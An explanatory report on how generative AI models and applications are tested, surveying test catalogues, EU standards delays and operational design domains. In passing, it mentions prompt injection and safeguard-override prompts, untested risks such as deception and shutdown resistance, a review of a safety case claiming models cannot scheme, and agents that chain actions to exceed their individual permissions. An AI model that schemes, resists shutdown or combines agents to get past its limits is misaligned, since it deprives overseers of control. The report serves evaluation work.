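# Testing generative AI models: the basic research still needed, and why adoption runs ahead of it

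## What testing a product requires, and what generative models change

A generative model is an AI model that produces new text, images, code or actions in response to open-ended input. Most people first encountered one through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Companies and public bodies now use generative models in medicine, law, education and software development, and testing is the usual way to establish whether the resulting products work. Engineers have tested bridges, drugs and aircraft for generations and largely agree on how to do it, but many aspects of AI evaluation still have no universally accepted methods, as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes.

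### The chain of an ordinary product test

An ordinary product test starts from a specification of what the product must do or be. Each requirement needs a checkable criterion, a method of checking it, and a threshold for passing. A tester then carries out the checks, and someone with the authority to decide determines what happens to the product.

NASA's systems engineering handbook gives the example of a safety pin that must carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight" in black letters. The requirement is also the criterion, the method is to look at the flag, and the threshold is full compliance. Other requirements need different methods. To show that a pilot can reach every control, engineers can have one perform flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up. Where no hardware exists yet, they calculate or simulate. A test in the strict sense, which collects detailed data under controlled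 conditions, takes the most resources. If testers find a discrepancy, they stop, write a report, and determine whether the product or the test procedure caused it. A certifying authority then reviews the evidence and decides whether the design may fly. NASA does this once per design, unless the design changes.

All of this is verification, which checks a product against its specification. NASA describes it as proof that the product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation checks whether the product does what the customer needs in the place where the customer will use it. Engineers verify a product in a controlled setting, whereas validation tests it with typical users under realistic conditions. A product can pass one check and fail the other. For example, an application is a product built on a model for a stated use, such as a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits.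 The chatbot may answer within five seconds and cite the current regulation every time, as its specification requires, but claimants may still not know which form to fill in.

A tester can also examine how a product's makers work instead of the product itself. Poretschkin, in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, calls this process testing and says that it rests on the assumption that good processes lead to good AI applications. Much existing AI certification is process testing. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, reported that accredited schemes dealt mostly with management practices or with single aspects of performance, mainly because the technical questions were still being researched.

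For AI the assumption is doubtful. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) point out that the training of a large model is close to chaotic, so slight changes in its starting values can lead to very different models, though these often perform about equally well overall. A careful team can therefore still end up with a model that fails at the job. But testing the product without examining the process can be just as misleading. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers randomly split 112,120 images from 30,805 patients into a training set and a test set, so images of the same patients appeared in both. The model had memorised features of individual patients, which the test score alone could not reveal. When the developers later kept all of each patient's images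 in the same set, performance dropped.

### The chain on a narrow learned system

Conventional software comes in modules, so testers can check each one separately and combine the results. Poretschkin explains that a neural network usually cannot be divided this way, so they have to test it as a whole. Nessler and colleagues warn that even when a model handles three or four similar inputs correctly, it may fail on another that lies among them. They propose testing statistically, by drawing cases at random from the conditions in which the system will work and using its success rate to estimate how often it will succeed in future. The cases must be both complete and representative of real use, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) identifies proving both as the real challenge in testing AI systems.

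Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a system that detects scratches in the paint of metal parts. Its specification first describes the intended use. The system will inspect photographs of a certain resolution, showing parts of certain sizes and colours from one type of machine at various sites in Austria. Together with a rule for drawing samples, this description defines the application domain, which consists of the inputs and conditions the system has to handle and how often each occurs.

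The criterion is the share of parts that the system sorts correctly into faulty and intact. That share depends on which parts the tester picks, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing the sampling rule. Suppose that 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. On a random sample from production, a detector could score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the tester instead takes equal numbers of each colour, a detector that is perfect on blue parts needs 60% on red ones to reach the same score. Either sampling rule can be reasonable, since a factory that rarely makes red parts may not want them to count for half the result.

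The next step is to set a threshold. For a learned system, this is a minimum performance requirement, which the developers derive from the risk of the use, such as the consequences of a missed scratch and who would bear them. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tells developers to quantify their requirements first so that somebody can check them objectively. The test must also include enough cases. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a classifier must exceed 90% accuracy, and a score of 94% justifies a pass on 200 cases but not on 100. A classifier with a true accuracy of only 90% would score at least 94% in about 12% of 100-case tests, above the customary limit of 5%, but in only about 3% of 200-case tests.

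In TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* scheme, the decision is a certificate, followed by a yearly monitoring audit and a new certification after three years. If the developers modify the model in the meantime, the old test result no longer applies. The scheme has a counterpart for every part of the ordinary testing chain, but it covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. TÜV AUSTRIA says it deliberately started with supervised learning because such models have clearly defined problems and allow formal validation.

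### What generative models change

The scratch detector receives only photographs of painted parts, while a chatbot receives whatever people type, such as a tax question, a forty-page contract, half a sentence in dialect or an attempt to talk it out of its rules. Carmakers have a systematic way of describing the conditions for which they design an automated vehicle. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, consider it practically impossible to write a similar description for a general-purpose model, that is, a generative model that can serve many tasks and on which others build applications. Without such a description, a tester has no defined set of inputs from which to draw a random sample. The two common substitutes are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models, and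 red teaming, which is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Neither yields the kind of figure on which the scratch detector's certificate is based. Nessler and colleagues accept benchmarks for comparing methods in research but object to them for certification, because once money depends on a fixed test set, nobody can rule out that information from it will be used in training. Red teamers choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble, so their findings prove that a failure exists but don't show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

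The outputs are harder to judge, too. A part has a scratch or it does not, whereas a hundred different summaries of the same report may all be acceptable. Mock and colleagues ask how anyone can assess whether a given summary is correct, let alone do so automatically. Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, give the example of customer service, where a reply fails if it is polite but wrong, or accurate but rude. Older test tools look for a particular string of characters in the output, which helps little when the right answer can take many forms. Developers therefore often use a model grader, an AI model that scores another model's outputs. This makes large tests practical, but the grader makes errors of its own. Hudson and colleagues noted that the different ways of judging outputs had yet to be compared task by task. They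 also found that, in a popular collection of 76 benchmarks, 74 tested correctness, one fairness and one robustness, with none for privacy or security.

Even with a fixed question and a reliable grader, a tester can learn little from one answer, because the same input can give different outputs. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, and the software usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness. If a model recommends a dangerous dose in one of every fifty answers to the same question, a tester who asks once will miss the fault 98% of the time. The tester has to ask each question many times to estimate how often the model fails. Mock and colleagues report that models are also very sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt, the text given to the model. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, add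 that some risks, such as harmful emotional attachment, develop only as people talk to these systems over long periods, so testing a single exchange would not reveal them.

Finally, one model serves thousands of uses. According to Mock and colleagues, in the first six months after OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, developers produced more than 900, and online markets offered over 100,000 ready-made prompts. People also find unforeseen uses for other products, such as personal computers and medicines. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this, but say generative systems differ because developers often design them to be open-ended from the start. This makes testing harder because a threshold depends on the risk of a particular use. Software that recognises people in camera images can switch on a porch light or help run a regional train without a driver. A miss rate that hardly matters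 for the light could be deadly on the track, so no single minimum makes sense for both.

Mock and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify that a general-purpose model "can do everything", and that testers should assess the application instead. This restores much of the ordinary testing chain. An office that runs a benefits chatbot knows roughly who will use it, what they will ask about and what harm a wrong answer can do. But it still has to deal with free-text inputs and outputs, and with answers that vary from one attempt to the next.

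### What "basic research" means here

In the testing of generative models, basic research means the search for general knowledge of how to measure these systems. It might establish under what conditions a model grader's verdicts match those of qualified people, or when a failure rate in a test carries over to real conversations. Every tester can use such results, whereas an office that adds a thousand questions on housing benefit to its test learns more about its own chatbot. Basic research usually suggests work with no application in view, but Weidinger and colleagues call for "use-inspired basic research", aimed at the properties of AI systems that matter for their performance and safety in use.

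Weidinger and colleagues compare the evaluation of AI to the development of the thermometer. Early thermometers gave divergent readings, and taking more readings with them would not have settled which was right. Investigators had to find a liquid that responded reliably, and their attempts at calibration led to a better understanding of temperature itself. On this view, a science of evaluation needs theories that produce testable hypotheses and instruments whose results are consistent and hold beyond the test setting, and it has to keep refining both. Weidinger and colleagues contrast this with the current habit of producing benchmarks while expecting them to become much less useful, or obsolete, within a few months.

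The objection that the science already exists and people simply fail to apply it is strong for the scratch detector but not for general-purpose models. Nessler and colleagues trace the necessary statistical techniques back more than forty years, and in 2023 they criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act for not requiring them. They mean their method to be general, and count the appropriateness of output statements among the things a tester can measure by tallying good and bad cases. But the tally requires a domain to sample from and an agreed way of telling good from bad, and a tester of a general-purpose model has neither. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms also co-authored the 2025 white paper by Schweighofer and colleagues, which leaves the assessment of such models to future work where they have no specific intended use.

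## How far test catalogues lagged behind public use, 2021 to 2026

A year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, OpenAI counted about 100 million weekly users, rising to 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. These figures leave out people who used only a rival's model, and a weekly user may have made only one request. They are still good enough to compare with the dates when test catalogues became available to testers.

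A test catalogue is a published list of criteria for a class of systems, with the methods and evidence for checking each one. Several existed before ChatGPT, so publication dates alone would understate the lag. It also matters whether a catalogue covers generative models, and whether a tester can use it to measure something or only to collect documents.

### The catalogues of 2021

Austrian and German institutions started early. TÜV AUSTRIA began working with the machine learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019, and in 2021 they published what Schweighofer and colleagues describe as one of the world's first audit catalogues for trustworthy AI. Auditors have since applied its criteria to several systems in production. Its criteria are the most measurable of the early catalogues, but its scope is the narrowest because the scheme built on it covers only supervised learning.

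Fraunhofer IAIS published its catalogue in German in July 2021. The English version, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, but it was a translation of the 2021 text. The examples in its abstract are systems that assess loan or job applications, detect pedestrians or check car bodies for faults. An assessor could examine a chatbot for the same qualities, such as fairness and reliability, but would still need a way to score free text. Michael Mock, who co-wrote the catalogue, addressed general-purpose models in a separate paper in 2024. Fraunhofer IAIS says its *AI Assessment Catalog* offers established indicators for quantifying targets "where possible", along with guidance on documenting the measures a developer has taken.

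The third catalogue, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), came from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). AIC4 adds criteria for machine learning to an older catalogue for cloud computing. The BSI wrote AIC4 with techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks in mind, and gives image classification and the processing of text or speech as typical uses. A language model offered over the internet could fit that description, but the examples don't include text generation.

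An AIC4 audit mostly produces documents. For robustness, a system's ability to keep working when inputs are unusual or hostile, the provider has to analyse what could go wrong and put safeguards in place. The auditor describes these in a report, and the customer decides whether they are good enough. The BSI does not choose the auditors or read their reports, and nobody issues a certificate. The BSI also concedes that it is an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability. It has decided not to update AIC4, on the grounds that international work on test criteria and methods is still under way and changing quickly.

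### What the BSI told the Bundestag

On 24 May 2023, almost six months after ChatGPT's release, the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a public hearing on generative AI. The committee first asked the experts how the EU's planned AI Act should deal with the technology. The BSI (2023) replied that the requirements should depend on the application and its risk, and that there should be proof that a system meets them. It added that suitable test criteria, methods and tools for proving this were still missing.

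The BSI's admission applied to AI systems in general, not only chatbots. Its own AIC4 was two years old by then, and the agency evidently did not consider it a sufficient basis for such proof. It said it was working with partners in research and industry to define such a basis, which they would then bring into international standards.

By contrast, the BSI had already identified many risks. Nine days before the hearing, it had released the first version of an overview of the opportunities and risks of large language models. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024) is a later revision of that overview. In its answers to the committee, the agency mentioned invented facts, insecure program code, leaks of confidential inputs and hidden instructions that manipulate a model. It told the committee that criteria and test methods for fairness were still being researched. It also knew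 of no fully reliable way to recognise or mark machine-written text.

Another difficulty was that few applications come from a single maker. The BSI explained that showing an AI product running in a cloud to be secure requires evidence from the suppliers of the hardware, the platform, the software framework and the data, who may work under different countries' laws. A public office that buys a chatbot cannot produce most of this evidence itself. The agency wanted the highest priority given to developing international standards for the whole supply chain.

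The committee also asked about the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The BSI did not support the pause, because it saw no effective way to enforce one. Instead, it wanted to keep such systems out of critical areas unless they had passed effective tests. Given its first answer, this would have kept them out until somebody developed the tests.

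The BSI told the committee that a legal distinction between generative and other AI was unhelpful because the risk lies in the application. That argument concerns which requirements should apply. It doesn't settle whether generative models needed their own test catalogues, because it leaves open how a tester can tell whether a free-text answer meets those requirements.

### The first catalogues for generative models

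The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore published *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, an early attempt to collect testing methods, as a draft for discussion in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It sorts the available tests for large language models (LLMs), the generative models behind chatbots, into five groups: general capabilities, abilities in particular fields (such as law), safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses.

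Much of the material came from university researchers and the AI company DeepMind, so tests of language models existed well before anyone catalogued them. But the AI Verify Foundation found no agreed methodology for evaluating language models. Two teams could study the same attribute with different tests and scoring rules, and get different results for the same model. Red teams had no consistent rules for choosing or instructing their members.

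The survey also found large gaps. Most test sets were in English and relied on largely Western ideas of toxic or biased language. Relatively few tests covered medicine, law or finance. Among the extreme risks, the compilers found no tests for whether a model could deceive people, plan over long periods or assist with dangerous science, or whether it would resist being shut down, though they allowed that they might have missed work in progress. They nevertheless recommended that developers test five attributes in every language model before release, whatever its use: bias, factuality, toxic output, robustness and data governance. Data governance concerns whether a model repeats its training data or leaks information that users have given it.

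The catalogue covers the testing of models but not of the applications around them. An application connects a model to a company's documents, databases and procedures, and each connection adds a place where something can fail. To learn how to test whole applications, the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, drawn from Singapore and eight other places. In its report on the pilot, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the foundation says that much of the current work on AI testing still focuses on the safety of the underlying models.

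In January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary guide, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. It draws on experience from the pilot and explains how to test in more detail than the 2023 draft. Testers first check the application's answers without examining its components. If the answers are poor, they examine the components, such as the filters that screen inputs and outputs. To look for bias, a tester can change one attribute of a case and see whether the recommendation changes.

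The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile in July 2024 to supplement its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile lists twelve risks and about 200 actions for dealing with them, but sets no minimum scores for systems. NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluation followed in 2026. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a technical report on testing AI-based systems in 2020, and have since begun a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Their management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation runs its AI work.

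The BSI returned to the subject in 2025 with two catalogues for particular sectors. *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) came out in June. According to a summary of the same title by the consultancy d-fine, it has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, based on real cases from the financial sector. The other catalogue is a non-binding guide to using generative AI safely and traceably in public administration, from development to decommissioning, with guidelines for risk analysis, documentation and regular review.

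Accounts differ on how much testing the two catalogues specify. The BSI says the finance catalogue suggests suitable test methods and tools, and d-fine says it does so for every criterion. But in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), an article by the German security firm usd, the consultant Nicole Trebel writes that neither catalogue defines specific methods, thresholds or testing processes, and that both leave a great deal to the companies using them. Both accounts can be true if the finance catalogue suggests methods without prescribing any. A bank would then know which kinds of test suit a criterion, but would choose the test and the passing score itself. Auditors can evidently work with that, since a colleague of Trebel's reports that such audits are already under way in the financial sector.

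| Published | Catalogue | Covers generative models? | Tests and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | TÜV AUSTRIA audit catalogue | No, only supervised learning | Statistical tests, with a threshold set from the risk of the use |
| July 2021, in English January 2023 | *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* | Not specifically | Indicators where possible, plus documentation; developers quantify their own targets |
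| 2021 | BSI, AI cloud services | Not specifically | Audit report on processes and safeguards; the customer judges whether they suffice |
| October 2023 | AI Verify Foundation, language models | Yes | Collection of existing tests, with five attributes as a minimum |
| July 2024 | NIST, generative AI profile | Yes | Suggested actions, no thresholds |
| June 2025 | BSI, finance | Not specifically | Suggested methods and tools; no thresholds, according to usd |
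| 2025 | BSI, generative AI in administration | Yes | Risk analysis, documentation and review; no thresholds, according to usd |
| January 2026 | IMDA, language-model applications | Yes, for text | Test procedures and named benchmarks; each organisation sets its own thresholds |

### The EU's late standards

All of these catalogues are voluntary. In the EU, the AI Act was supposed to go further by linking legal duties to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, the authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. Without a listed standard, the provider has to decide for itself what a requirement such as adequate robustness means in practice, and the authorities may disagree.

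The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, the month of the Bundestag hearing. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025. In June the Commission updated its request and gave them until August, a deadline they also missed.

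The legislators then postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's rules began to apply. It moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The text of the amendment lists the missing standards as one reason for the postponement.

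The first harmonised standard arrived in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI and therefore belongs to process testing. Providers can now follow an official standard for quality management, but not yet one for showing that the resulting system is accurate or robust. The European Parliament briefing describes the other requested standards as still under development. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

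Standards for general-purpose models are further behind still. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until standards could catch up, but the Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for them. It instead refers providers to a code of practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. However, the European Parliament briefing points out that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption that a provider complies.

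### Which parts of the lag have closed

Test criteria have advanced the most of the three things the BSI found missing in May 2023, at least in identifying what to look for. The minimum lists in Singapore's 2023 draft and the 2026 Starter Kit are nearly the same. Factuality has become "hallucination and inaccuracy", toxic output has become "undesirable content", and data governance has narrowed to data leakage. Bias now means bias in decisions, and robustness has become resistance to prompts designed to override an application's safeguards. An office planning to test its chatbot no longer has to invent a list of basic risks. It is harder to turn a risk into something a tester can count, and the Starter Kit offers no ready-made benchmark for bias or data leakage because both depend too heavily on the application.

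Methods have improved unevenly. The IMDA guide explains how to design a test for each of its five risks, which the 2023 draft had largely left to the cited research. It also recommends ten benchmarks for common situations, but six were still in development when the guide appeared, including all three for factual accuracy. The finished ones dealt with harmful content and with attacks on the application. An office could therefore use an existing benchmark to test whether its chatbot would produce hate speech, but had to write its own questions or wait to test whether the chatbot got Singapore's law right.

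IMDA is gradually adding the recommended tests to Project Moonshot, a free testing toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation. In March 2024, the German standards institute DIN published *Artificial Intelligence*, an eleven-page specification with requirements for AI testing tools. A tool can run a thousand questions overnight, but the quality of its results depends on the questions and scoring rule it is given.

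What score counts as a pass remains unsettled. IMDA rejects a universal baseline because the threshold depends on the use, and concludes that each organisation must set its own. That is reasonable, but two hospitals with the same application could then choose different passing scores, and neither would have an official figure to support its choice. The EU's outstanding standards for high-risk uses could eventually narrow that freedom, but nobody has yet been asked to write standards for general-purpose models.

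The kinds of systems that need testing have also changed. The Starter Kit is for applications that generate text, such as question-answering systems and summarising tools. IMDA notes that AI agents, which take actions to carry out tasks, are entering the market daily, as are systems that also handle images or sound, and that both raise new concerns. It plans to refine and expand the kit in stages.

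## Defining what is tested and for which use

Before using any test catalogue, a tester has to define what is being tested and the conditions under which it is supposed to work, because a failure rate can't be interpreted without them. Makers of automated vehicles have the most developed method for describing these conditions, and testers of other AI systems have borrowed it.

### The operational design domain

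The engineering association SAE defines an operational design domain as the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. According to the British Standards Institution's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), these can include place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO's standard 34503 (2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of such conditions. It is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves within limits. ISO treats the domain as unlimited for a car at the highest level of automation, which could drive itself everywhere.

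Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) shows that a real description can be short. The company's robotaxis may use all types of road, at all speed limits and at any time of day or night, within an area marked on a map. They may drive in rain and fog, but they need a human driver when snow or ice is widespread on the road. If a car meets conditions outside these limits, its software is designed to be able to bring it into a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop.

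According to guidance from the University of York, developers who have defined such conditions have to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely while the conditions hold, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A tester therefore needs cases within the conditions, at their limits and outside them. If the developers can't demonstrate safety within the conditions, they may have to narrow them.

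In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles narrowed the operating domain it had approved for Waymo a year earlier. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the company's cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, after similar incidents in May. The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The approved statement listed freeways as a type of road but did not mention roadworks, which shows that an accurate description can be too coarse to reveal where a system fails.

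The British Standards Institution also uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions a system may actually meet, which can extend beyond those its designers had in mind. For example, a robotaxi might meet a snowstorm it wasn't designed for, and a chatbot can receive anything a visitor types.

### Adding a rule for drawing samples

A tester needs to know how often each permitted condition occurs to estimate a failure rate, and a list of conditions doesn't include this. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Stochastic Application Domain Definition* adds this information ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Nessler and colleagues explain that nobody can write a formula for the probability of every case a realistic application might meet. They propose instead describing a process clearly enough that independent engineers who know the field would understand it in the same way. The description must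 show how someone could, at least in theory, gather random cases one at a time until they cover the whole domain.

Schweighofer and colleagues divide the definition into three parts:

- **How the data arise.** For the scratch detector, this covers the type of machine and the places where it runs.
- **Technical conditions on the inputs.** These include the resolution of the photographs, the camera settings, and the sizes and colours of the parts.
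- **The sampling strategy.** This is the rule for drawing independent test cases, and it fixes how much each kind of case counts towards the score.

A company thinking of buying the detector can use the description of the data and the technical conditions to check whether the detector suits its machine. It also needs the sampling strategy to work out what the advertised score would mean for its own production.

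The detector described earlier, which was right on every blue part and wrong on every red one, scored 80% on a random sample from production because 80% of the parts were blue. The same detector would score only 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour, and both figures are correct.

Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions if they adjust the performance measure to match. For example, a tester could take equal numbers of each colour, report the two results separately (100% and 0%), and weight them by 80 and 20 to get the overall figure for production. This ensures that the rarer colour gets enough cases, but it only works if the tester knows the true shares and has realised that colour matters.

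Because the definition is a text, readers will interpret it slightly differently. To deal with this, Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law, which judges whether a label is accurate and complete by what the average consumer would expect. They likewise treat the true application domain as the combined understanding of reasonably informed users. This is probably good enough for metal parts. Even so, their auditors found faulty definitions in practice. For example, developers had trained and tested some systems only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended them for use throughout Europe.

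### Why a general-purpose model resists description

For a car, the description can list how pedestrians vary in size, clothing and position, and the times of day at which they appear. A tester can use this list to search systematically for weak spots and check whether the test data cover each combination. Mock and colleagues consider a comparable description practically impossible for a general-purpose model.

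Some language tasks can be limited in this way. Mock and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model had to work out from a text which side of a coin was facing up. The domain was texts with at most two coin flips, so a text with three was outside it. Likewise, a cake recipe is outside the domain of a chatbot that helps people fix their internet connection. For a general-purpose model, however, all of these texts are valid inputs, as is nearly everything else people write. A description of its domain therefore excludes almost nothing and doesn't help a tester decide what to include in a test.

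Benchmarks therefore stand in for targeted tests, but their results may not apply to a particular job. Mock and colleagues point out that a model that summarises general texts well may do worse on legal texts or tenders, where even a human needs specialist knowledge to recognise what is important.

They argue that nobody can establish whether a general-purpose model is trustworthy apart from a particular use, partly because the risk depends on the use. Another reason they give is that improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another. For example, making a model fairer can make it less accurate, and how much accuracy to give up for fairness depends on the application.

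In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) had reached a similar diagnosis a few months after ChatGPT's release. Khlaaf argued that most assessments of algorithms audited general properties without considering the conditions of use, and that general models had so many possible applications that evaluating their risks was intractable. Unlike Mock and colleagues, Khlaaf proposed operational design domains for general models, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks because Khlaaf's method assesses risks within a selected application.

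### Testing the application or testing the model

One response is to test each application for its stated use. Mock and colleagues set out six steps for developing and testing an application that is built on a general-purpose model:

1. Define what the application should do and which inputs it should accept.
2. Analyse the risks of that use, and choose metrics and target values.
3. Select a suitable model, with the help of public benchmarks.
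4. Select data for development and for testing.
5. Develop the application and test it against the targets.
6. Monitor its quality during operation.

Every later step depends on first stating the use and the domain. The risks of that use determine the target values, and the test data have to cover that domain. The developer uses benchmarks only when comparing models to choose one.

The other response is to test the model itself, either for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone build a weapon) or for general traits (such as a tendency to invent facts). The lack of a defined domain matters less for abilities, because one clear demonstration shows that a model can do something, however rarely ordinary users would ask for it. Testing the model once is also more efficient than testing every application built on it, since any of them may inherit the ability. But if testers don't find an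 ability, they may not have tried the right prompts. Traits are harder to test because how often a model invents facts depends on what people ask it, so testers again face the problem of choosing a sample.

A test of the model needs a stated scope too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind had argued that its models could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers found the main claim very broad, although the case apparently dealt only with severe harm from misaligned goals. They couldn't tell whether it also covered harm from mistakes or from people misusing a scheming model. It was also unclear whether the company had used the case in deciding to release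 Gemini 2.5. Someone who read only the main claim could easily have thought the models safer than the evidence supported.

### What both approaches leave uncovered

An application test covers the stated use, but people also use applications for other things. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform with a chatbot meant to explain how to configure the software. A user might ask it for a diagnosis, and answering could breach regulations even if the diagnosis were correct. The test should therefore include such questions, with a refusal or a redirection as the correct response.

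*OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models set up for one purpose would accept the questions they were meant to answer and refuse the rest. None did so reliably, though additional prompts that steered the models back to their task helped substantially.

Testers can decide which off-topic questions matter most, since they can't list them all. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) recommends defining a target domain and a separate set of outside content to actively protect against. For a medical chatbot, advice on tax fraud belongs in the second set because it is harmful and some people would be eager to get it. Requests for poems are harmless, but they might belong there too because a large number of them could use up computing capacity.

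This approach still assumes an application with a purpose. Someone who uses a general assistant as a therapist may be using it in a way no developer specified, so there may be no application test for that use. A test for dangerous abilities would probably miss it too, because comforting people is not a dangerous ability. So neither approach covers everyday harm from unplanned uses of general assistants. Weidinger and colleagues compare the problem to doctors prescribing drugs for unapproved purposes. The side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate, so health authorities rely on reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers after a drug is on the market.

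The boundary of the tested system is hard to define when that system is an agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, treats an agent's tools as defining what it can do. An agent that can only read data has limited direct impact, whereas one with general-purpose tools for taking action can do far more, including things nobody had in mind when connecting the tools.

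Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a description for agents at banks and similar firms. It applies to one particular installation, including the model version, the surrounding software, the tools, the access rights and the operating environment. The same product is a different risk when it can only read data in an isolated test environment than when it has access to live systems. They write the scope of a claim about an installation D as

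S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the degree of autonomy, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C the controls that contain the agent. A tester can try to refute each element. For example, the claim about permitted actions fails if the agent's access rights would let it do something on the prohibited list.

Under this proposal, if the agent can pass work to another agent, the description must include what the second agent may do on its behalf. Otherwise a tester could miss what the agents can do together. For example, one agent might retrieve data, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it, although none could make the payment alone. When the other agents belong to a different company, the tester may be unable to examine them.

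Some firms also run platforms on which employees continually build new agents. The payments company Stripe has one that connects to more than a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues describe the domain of such platforms as open by construction, and consider a single description of a whole platform too broad to commit anyone to anything. They would test the platform only for limits that must hold in every session, for example, that no agent can reach data outside its authorised context. One violation disproves the claim that a limit always holds, so testers don't need to know how often each kind of request occurs. But even if the limits hold, the agents may do their permitted work badly. The proposal is a working draft, and it is not yet known whether descriptions of this kind help testers find failures.

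### A domain definition for a housing-benefit chatbot

Suppose a town in Germany wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit. The town expects 80% of the questions to be in German and 20% in other languages. It has chosen a general-purpose model and now has to define what to test.

It should begin with the users. Nessler and colleagues stress that the risk of an assistant depends on who is supposed to use it. The makers of a car's navigation system may assume that an experienced driver can judge whether a suggested route is passable. An app that identifies mushrooms, on the other hand, will probably attract people who can't tell whether its answer is right and may eat the mushroom. The housing-benefit chatbot is closer to the mushroom app, since people who already know the rules have little reason to ask. The town's definition could look like this:

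| Part of the definition | Content |
|---|---|
| Use and users | Residents, and people helping them, ask who qualifies for housing benefit, how to apply, which documents they need and which deadlines apply. Most have no legal training and may act on an answer without checking it. |
| How the inputs arise | People type questions into a chat window on the town's website at any hour, often on a phone and sometimes with an official letter in front of them. 80% of questions are in German and 20% in other languages, mainly Turkish, Arabic, Ukrainian and English. |
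| Technical conditions | Text only, up to 2,000 characters per message, without attachments. The chatbot uses one named version of the model with fixed instructions, and searches the current regulations and the town's forms. It cannot open claimants' files or take actions. |
| Sampling strategy | Draw questions at random from a pilot with residents, in equal numbers from German and from the other languages. Report the two results separately, then weight them 80 to 20 for an overall figure. |
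| Outside the domain | The chatbot refers questions about other benefits, tax or immigration law to the responsible office. It does not predict decisions on individual claims, and it passes people who are about to lose their home to a member of staff. |

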